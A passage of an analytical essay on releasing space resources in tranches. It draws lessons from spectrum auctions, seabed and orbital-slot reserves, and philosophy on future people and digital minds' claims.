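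A space agreement would need a body whose power to release tranches doesn't depend on regular renewal. Otherwise, any party could block renewal until the others conceded something unrelated. Keeping the remainder closed during such a dispute is the safer default, but people who had already won a share should still receive it. A fixed quota also creates a risk that officials in a hurry will neglect weaker claimants. The FCC cited the 2027 deadline among its reasons for not letting Native American tribes claim upper C-band licences over their own lands before the auction.

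### Use it or lose it

Companies sometimes buy spectrum to resell it later or to keep it from rivals. The FCC discourages this with build-out duties, which require licence holders to offer service by a certain date. In the upper C-band, they must cover 45% of the people in each licence area within two years of the satellite users' deadline to leave, and 80% within six. (Another passage of the FCC's order gives one year and five.) A company that misses the first target has a year less to meet the second, and one that misses the second automatically loses its licence for that area. Private networks for a company's own use don't count towards these targets.

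A company's deadline for using its frequencies is counted from the date they are due to be clear of existing users, not from the date it gets its licence. A deadline for using a star system would similarly have to allow for the journey there.

But such duties could defeat the purpose of a staged division. They would push owners to settle quickly and use up material they might prefer to save, much as the Homestead Act pushed families onto land before it was worth farming. An annual fee for holding a claim would discourage hoarding with less pressure to build, although it would be hardest on poor owners.

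Build-out duties also do little to stop one company from holding too much. The FCC declined to set an advance cap on how much of the upper C-band a company may win, and will review the winners' holdings case by case. That is reasonable when the regulator can refuse a licence, but an agreement among rival powers would be safer with a cap from the start, because there might be no one strong enough to refuse the winner afterwards.

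### Bands that nobody owns

Wi-Fi routers and many other devices can use some bands without a licence, provided they keep to power limits and tolerate interference. These open bands are the nearest thing in spectrum policy to a permanent reserve. The broadcast auction added a little to them, with 14 of the 84 megahertz it cleared going to wireless microphones and unlicensed devices, according to Microwave Journal's *FCC's Broadcast Incentive Auction Frees 70 MHz for Mobile Broadband*. Engineers needed gaps around the phone signals anyway, so leaving those gaps open sacrificed little.

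The FCC could change the rules for these bands, but it would face opposition from the owners of a vast number of devices. An empty region of space would have no such defenders. Opening it to telescopes and passing probes might create some, since their operators, unlike settlers, would use the region without consuming it.

Congress also barred the FCC from using its restored auction power on two bands that the military uses, which total 1,350 megahertz. That is considerably more than the 800 megahertz it ordered the government to sell. Like the Wi-Fi bands, the military bands have a powerful group of users who want them left alone.

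### Frequencies do not wear out

Taking spectrum back may be slow and expensive, but once a station stops broadcasting, the next user can use its whole frequency. The same is true of an orbital slot once its satellite has gone. A settler who has turned a planet into habitats can't return the planet, so compensation could buy back only what was left.

Delay also wastes spectrum but not solid matter in space. Each year that a band sits empty, the phone calls it could have carried are lost, but an asteroid left alone for a century will still be there. The pressure to release spectrum quickly is therefore a poor guide to how fast people should release solid matter in space.

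Spectrum licences also expire. Those in the upper C-band last 15 years. Expiry gives the FCC less power than it seems to, because the FCC normally renews a licence if the holder has provided a service. Television licences last only eight years, and the government still chose to pay stations $10 billion instead of waiting for their licences to expire. A space agreement that relied on leases to keep the first division reversible would have to deny tenants any right to renewal from the start, and would need the means to remove them.

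Sunlight is the resource in space most like spectrum, so fixed-term licences could work for solar collectors if an authority could still switch the collectors off when the term ended.

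## Holding resources back for future people and digital minds

Most of the people who could ever use space do not exist yet, so they cannot bid in an auction at the first division. If Earth's population stayed at eight billion for another 500 million years, and each person lived 80 years, 5 × 10¹⁶ more people would be born. That is about six million for everyone alive now, and settling other stars could raise the number enormously. Without a reserve, these future people would get only what earlier owners chose to leave, sell or give them.

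### Enough and as good

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people can make unowned land their own by working it, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

Locke's proviso, that anyone who takes unowned resources must leave enough and as good for others, is hard to satisfy when the stock is fixed and newcomers keep arriving. Robert Nozick set out the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If Y takes the last free plot and leaves nothing for Z, Y breaks the proviso. X, who took the plot before that, left Y with nothing Y could rightfully take, so X broke it too. The same reasoning applies to everyone before X, back to the first person who took anything.

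A small first tranche postpones the problem for a very long time. The table shows how many later people could each receive as much as one of today's eight billion people would get from an equal split of the first tranche.

| First tranche | Further shares of the same size | Time until they run out, at 130 million births a year | Doublings of the number of claimants until they run out |
|---|---|---|---|
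| Solar system | 8 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²¹ years | 66 |
| Stars within 1,000 light-years | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁵ years | 47 |
| A tenth of the reachable universe | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 550 years | 3.3 |

Even if only a tenth of space were divided equally among people alive today, giving each newborn a share of the same size would use up the other nine tenths in about 550 years at today's birth rate.

The proviso requires leaving others resources that are "as good" as well as sufficient in quantity. A star thousands of light-years away is not as good as a share of the Sun, and nobody can leave a second Sun next to Earth. People could address this by reassigning shares of sunlight in each generation, so the proviso supports leasing nearby resources as well as reserving distant ones.

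Nozick preferred a weaker condition, under which people may take something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. That would permit much larger first tranches, since an unsettled galaxy is of little use to anyone. The philosopher David Schmidtz adds that latecomers usually gain from earlier ownership, as people today live far better than the first farmers did. This is a good argument about land that owners improve, but a much weaker one about a galaxy that someone holds on paper for millions of years before a ship arrives.

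### What Rawls would ask people to save

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked how much people would require each generation to save for the next if they did not know which generation they belonged to. His answer, the just savings principle, requires each generation to contribute its fair share towards building and keeping just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, people need only maintain them.

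Rawls was thinking mainly of factories, knowledge and laws, which people have to build by consuming less. Leaving a galaxy alone takes no such effort. But he requires only that later people have enough to live under just institutions, which may take a tiny fraction of the reachable universe. On his view, a reserve does not have to give everyone who will ever live an equal share.

The case for a larger reserve is that it would limit the first generation's power over later people. If the first generation owns everything, later people will depend on the owners for energy and a place to live, however generous the owners are. It would be hard to keep courts and elections fair between the two groups. A follower of Rawls could therefore want a reserve large enough to keep later people independent, which is more than they need to survive but much less than an equal share.

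### Whether people who do not exist have claims

The obvious objection to holding resources back is that nobody can wrong a person who does not exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the "person-affecting" view behind this objection and quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If existing people have duties only to each other, they may divide everything among themselves.

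Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version has consequences most people reject. It would imply that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and perhaps a reason not to if doing so would burden the present generation at all. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, and allow for a reserve.

Another, more direct reply is that a reserve only provides for people who come to exist, without assuming any duty to create them. Courts similarly enforce trusts for grandchildren who were not born when the trust began. By the second release, the claimants will exist and can press their claims like anyone else. This reply also limits how large the reserve needs to be, because it gives no reason to provide for people who never come to exist.

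Derek Parfit found a harder version of the objection. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they change who exists. Suppose people today use up everything, and those born in 300 years are poor as a result. Under a more careful policy those people would never have been born, so the depletion made none of them worse off. Parfit still thought it was wrong, and most people agree, but philosophers dispute why. The puzzle matters less for a release within a few decades, since many of the claimants would be people already alive or their children.

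### Minds that get more from each watt

Digital minds pose problems for equal shares that human children do not. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing. They list nine ways that digital minds might qualify, including lower living costs, faster thought and pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce.

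In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Present figures give about the same ratio. World energy supply averages about 2,400 watts per person, enough for 120 minds at 20 watts each, which is roughly what a human brain uses.

If a government uses a tranche to pay humans and digital minds an equal basic income, and the digital minds multiply, the payment falls towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be too little for a human. If the government instead aims to give the most benefit per unit of energy, nearly all the money goes to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding both results requires either favouring humans or restricting how fast digital minds reproduce.

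*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates two cases: one mind might gain more from a watt than any human could, or many ordinary minds might outweigh humans only by their numbers. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters when designing a release rule, because limits on copying can address the second case but not a single mind that could make better use of a galaxy than a million people could.

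Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. To a mind running a thousand times faster, waiting a century for its share would feel like 100,000 years. Many digital minds might be erased before then, because their owners could save money by running new models on the same hardware, and a share released later would be worth nothing to the erased minds.

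Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could still serve both sides extremely well. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, someone who wanted the greatest total wellbeing would have nearly everything they wanted, and ordinary humans might find this split over 90% as good as owning everything. The 90% figure is about right if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources. Measured by starlight, an equal share of the reachable universe adds about 77 units to a person's satisfaction compared with today's energy use, and a ten-thousandth of that share adds 68, or 88% as much.

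This fits well with a small first tranche. All the stars within 1,000 light-years make up far less than 0.01% of the reachable universe, so humans could take the whole tranche without leaving digital minds noticeably poorer. Shulman and Bostrom say the difficulty is stopping either side from taking the rest later.

### How many claimants the Sun can support

The Sun could power 2 × 10²⁵ digital minds at 20 watts each. A population of ten billion would reach that number after about 51 doublings. Copying software takes very little time, so the population's growth would depend on how fast people could build computers and solar collectors. If industry doubled every year, the population would reach the limit in about 51 years, roughly halfway to a second release set for a century from now.

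After that, the power available from the first tranche would limit the number of claimants. Adding the 10,000 or so stars that ships could reach in a century would not raise the limit much by then, because it would allow at most 13 more doublings.

Even if minds filled the solar system, equal shares of a new tranche would not make anyone poor. If people released a tenth of the reachable universe and split it among 2 × 10²⁵ minds, each would get 2 × 10²⁰ watts, about ten million times what all of humanity uses now. Ten billion humans would together receive the equivalent of 5,000 Suns, but the whole tranche would contain the equivalent of 10¹⁹ Suns, so those humans would have almost no influence over its use.

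Reopening the first tranche would be far more dangerous. An equal split of the Sun among the same minds would give each 20 watts, but a human body needs about 100 watts in food alone. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds had one vote each and made up a large majority of voters, they could control the whole system of property. Any scheme that admits newcomers to later tranches should therefore prevent a simple majority from redistributing holdings from the first one.

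The limit on numbers has loopholes. A person could make a trillion copies, register them and switch them off, since stored copies use almost no power. Requiring claimants to be running on the day would help, but a mind running at a thousandth of normal speed might need only about a thousandth of the power, so the same power could run a thousand times as many. Officials could count computation instead of minds, but that would mostly reward whoever already owned the most energy, so the second division would largely repeat the first.

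### Whether copies count as one

When the critic of *AI 2040* proposed releasing space in shells, one reader objected that people could break the process by cloning themselves, or by quickly having many children and secretly shaping them to be loyal. The critic answered that clones of one entity could count as that entity, and that forcing loyalty on children who are not clones would probably violate the Universal Rights in *AI 2040*.

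Counting copies as one claimant works well at first but gets harder as the copies lead different lives. Two copies that have spent a century apart, or what feels to them like 100,000 years, may have no more in common than cousins. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one. People could also cheat the rule by changing each copy slightly and calling it a child. Proving that a child's loyalty was forced would be even harder, since human parents influence their children's values all the time.

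The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose ten claimants take part in the first division. Before the second, nine of them have one child each, and the tenth makes 91 copies of itself.

| Rule for the second tranche | Share of the copier's line | Share of each other line |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every mind | 84% | 1.8% |
| Copies count as one claimant | 5% | 11% |
| Fixed share for each lineage | 10% | 10% |
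| Newcomers only, copies included | 91% | 1% |
| Newcomers only, copies excluded | 0% | 11% |

A reserve that only newcomers can claim is the easiest kind to exploit if copies count as newcomers. Even if copies don't count, present claimants would have no later tranche to forfeit by breaking the agreement, so the reserve would give them much less reason to cooperate.

Giving each lineage a fixed share removes the gain from copying, because the original claimant's descendants, whether copies or children, divide that share among themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same approach to voting, where someone who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. However, an only child would inherit eight times as much as a child with seven siblings, and the shares set in the first round would last forever. The rule also needs a way to assign minds with no human ancestor to a lineage.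 A mind designed by a company could share the company's claim, but a company that received no share in the first round would have nothing to pass on.

Another approach is to make creators pay for the needs of the minds they create. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would restrict the practice, perhaps by quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans with that ability, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

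The bond's effect would depend almost entirely on its size. Someone with an equal share of the Sun has 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, enough to endow 2.5 × 10¹⁵ minds with 20 watts each. A bond that covered only bare survival would therefore prevent poverty but would hardly slow anyone who wanted to flood the next round with copies. If the bond had to equal a full share of the Sun, a person could create one mind only by giving up everything. A moderate bond combined with lineage shares would probably work best, because creators would provide for the minds they make and gain no extra claim on the reserve. Exempting ordinary human births would spare poor parents but would treat two kinds of newcomer differently.

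### Reserved sites on the seabed

Governments have already tried holding resources for latecomers on the seabed, where some areas are reserved for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a planned international mining company. For metal-rich nodules, an applicant from a developed country divides its proposed area into two parts of equal estimated value, and a commission of experts checks the values and recommends which part to reserve (International Seabed Authority, 2024).

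The method is like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Even if the experts couldn't tell which part was better and tossed a coin, the applicant would get half the total value on average, so it would gain nothing by cutting unevenly. The applicant also has to hand over its survey data. In a space agreement, the same requirement would reduce the advantage early owners have from knowing their neighbourhood best.

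By 2024 applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule sites. Contractors from developing countries had taken up 502,411 square kilometres of this, or 36%, and the Enterprise had used none. The seven sponsoring states were Tonga, Nauru, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica. Latecomers were defined generously, since Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and China has the second-largest economy.

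The Tongan and Nauruan contractors are both subsidiaries of The Metals Company, as EJIL: Talk! points out, so one Canadian firm controls about 30% of the reserved area in use. A reserve that poor claimants can use only through a rich partner gives them much less than its size suggests, though Tonga and Nauru presumably receive something for their sponsorship, and neither could easily have explored the deep ocean alone. People who were given a star but had no ships to reach it could end up in the same position.

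Companies found it difficult to survey two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt crusts, well enough to identify two equal sites, so the Authority let them choose between giving up a site and offering the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture. Every sulphide applicant chose the joint venture, and so did three of the four crust contractors. The fourth, a Russian ministry, gave up a site of 3,000 square kilometres. A promise of future profits costs a company nothing until mining starts, and the Enterprise is still not independent enough to collect. A space agreement should require applicants to hand over the resources themselves at the start.

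The Authority can also protect nodule sites only as far as it controls the seabed. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) found that companies had sought or received American rights to a large part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the Pacific's main nodule field. These claims covered about half as much area as the Authority had designated for mining there. Critics told Mongabay that this would benefit the United States and its companies instead of developing countries.

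In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that the United States is bound by customary duties to prevent pollution, even though it never joined the treaty. Mathlouthi treats those duties as separable from the treaty's terms on who gets the minerals. If that is right, a powerful state that stays outside an agreement may leave latecomers with some legal protection against damage but without the sites the agreement held for them.

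### An orbital slot for every state

The other system concerns satellites that stay above one point on the equator. Their signals interfere unless they keep some distance apart or use different frequencies, so good positions are limited. In the 1970s and 1980s, poorer countries feared that rich countries would fill the orbit before poorer ones could launch anything. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, responded by setting some frequencies aside. The ITU describes them as being for future use by all countries, particularly those not yet able to use them.

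Foggia and Mendas describe in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting* how a conference in 1977 gave each member state outside the Americas ten television channels, and a second conference added the Americas in 1983. In 1988, another plan gave every member a slot for general communications. Each slot consists of an orbital position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth to serve only the country's own territory.

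Few countries have used their 1988 slots directly. In the higher of the plan's two frequency ranges, ten had converted one into working frequency assignments, according to the ITU (2023): Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. No African state was among them, although Côte d'Ivoire had registered two networks for an African satellite organisation. Other satellites may use the same frequencies if they protect the reserved slots, and established operators have done so. France had 28 of the 126 networks on the list, including those it registered for the operator Eutelsat, and Russia had 17 of its own.

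James Bennett, a director of the Foresight Institute, considers the ITU's division a terrible way to share a commons. (The criticism is sometimes credited to the economist David Friedman, who spoke at the same seminar.) According to the Foresight Institute's summary, Bennett objects that one slot per country gives small nations large amounts of bandwidth to sell, and asks who should count as equal. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with over 1.4 billion, each have one slot in the 1988 plan, so Tuvalu has about 140,000 times as much per person.

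Bennett is right about the inequality, but resale seems a smaller problem for these slots, because a service limited to Tuvalu is worth little to a foreign company. A claim on a galaxy would have no such limit. If every state received an equal number of galaxies, the smallest states would have far more than their people could use, and rich buyers would know to approach them.

Counting people has its own weakness, which Bennett also mentions. Officials would have to take the count all at once, since otherwise people would have children or move to collect more. That is possible for a first tranche, but everyone would know the date of a tranche due in a century and could do either before the count.

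In his talk, Friedman argued that something should not be property if it is plentiful or hard to monitor, which suggests that some resources don't need to be reserved. He named orbital positions, resource-rich asteroids and places with a clear view of the Sun as scarce. On this reasoning, the reserve should include good sites near Earth as well as distant galaxies, because newcomers will feel the lack of nearby sites first.

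### Who speaks for absent claimants

The orbital plan left out states that did not exist in 1988. Fourteen ITU members had no slot in early 2023, mostly because they had joined later. Half of them, including Croatia, Georgia and South Sudan, had applied for one, but every slot they proposed conflicted with somebody else's. The ITU reported that new slots were becoming harder to find as more satellites entered the list. ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) shows that those seven had slots by March 2025, while Estonia, Latvia, Eritrea and four others, as well as Palestine, still had none. Member states told the ITU's radio bureau to contact them and help find positions.

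Even states that were in the plan from the start have been harmed by staying silent, because the rules for extra satellites long treated a country that did not object as having agreed. Interference therefore built up on many reserved television channels whose owners were not using them and may not have been keeping track. Uganda's channels were well protected in 2000, but by 2023 the calculated interference was around 150 times the permitted level. A conference in 2023 replaced degraded national channels in 40 cases, and outside the Americas any significant new interference now requires express consent.

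People who do not exist yet cannot object, so the same default would leave a reserve held for them unprotected. A release rule should count their silence as a refusal. It could also limit how long anyone else may use the reserve. A document from the ITU's 2023 conference quotes one such rule, under which extra satellites could use the planned frequencies for at most 15 years and could not displace a national slot without that country's agreement. Similar terms could work for a telescope in a reserved star system, but not for a settlement.

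Somebody would still have to enforce the refusal. The parties could appoint a guardian who can veto any change that shrinks the reserve but cannot open it, so bribing the guardian would achieve little. But the people who appoint a guardian can usually abolish the post. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace the first one when his term ended five years later. If a guardian's office had a 5% chance of being abolished each decade, it would have a 60% chance of surviving a century and a 0.6% chance of surviving a thousand years.

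Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that present people could design digital minds that sincerely support the privileges of existing humans, an option no human guardian has had. They think this might be defensible as part of a compromise, partly because a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences and has no natural default to follow. They also suggest that a large majority of contented digital minds, built to value the arrangement, could help preserve it.

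The same technique could empty a reserve. An owner who wanted the next tranche could create a billion newcomers who were sincerely happy to give up their shares. An agreement could reject waivers from any mind whose maker stood to gain from them. That would protect the reserve but would also deny those minds a choice that every other claimant had.
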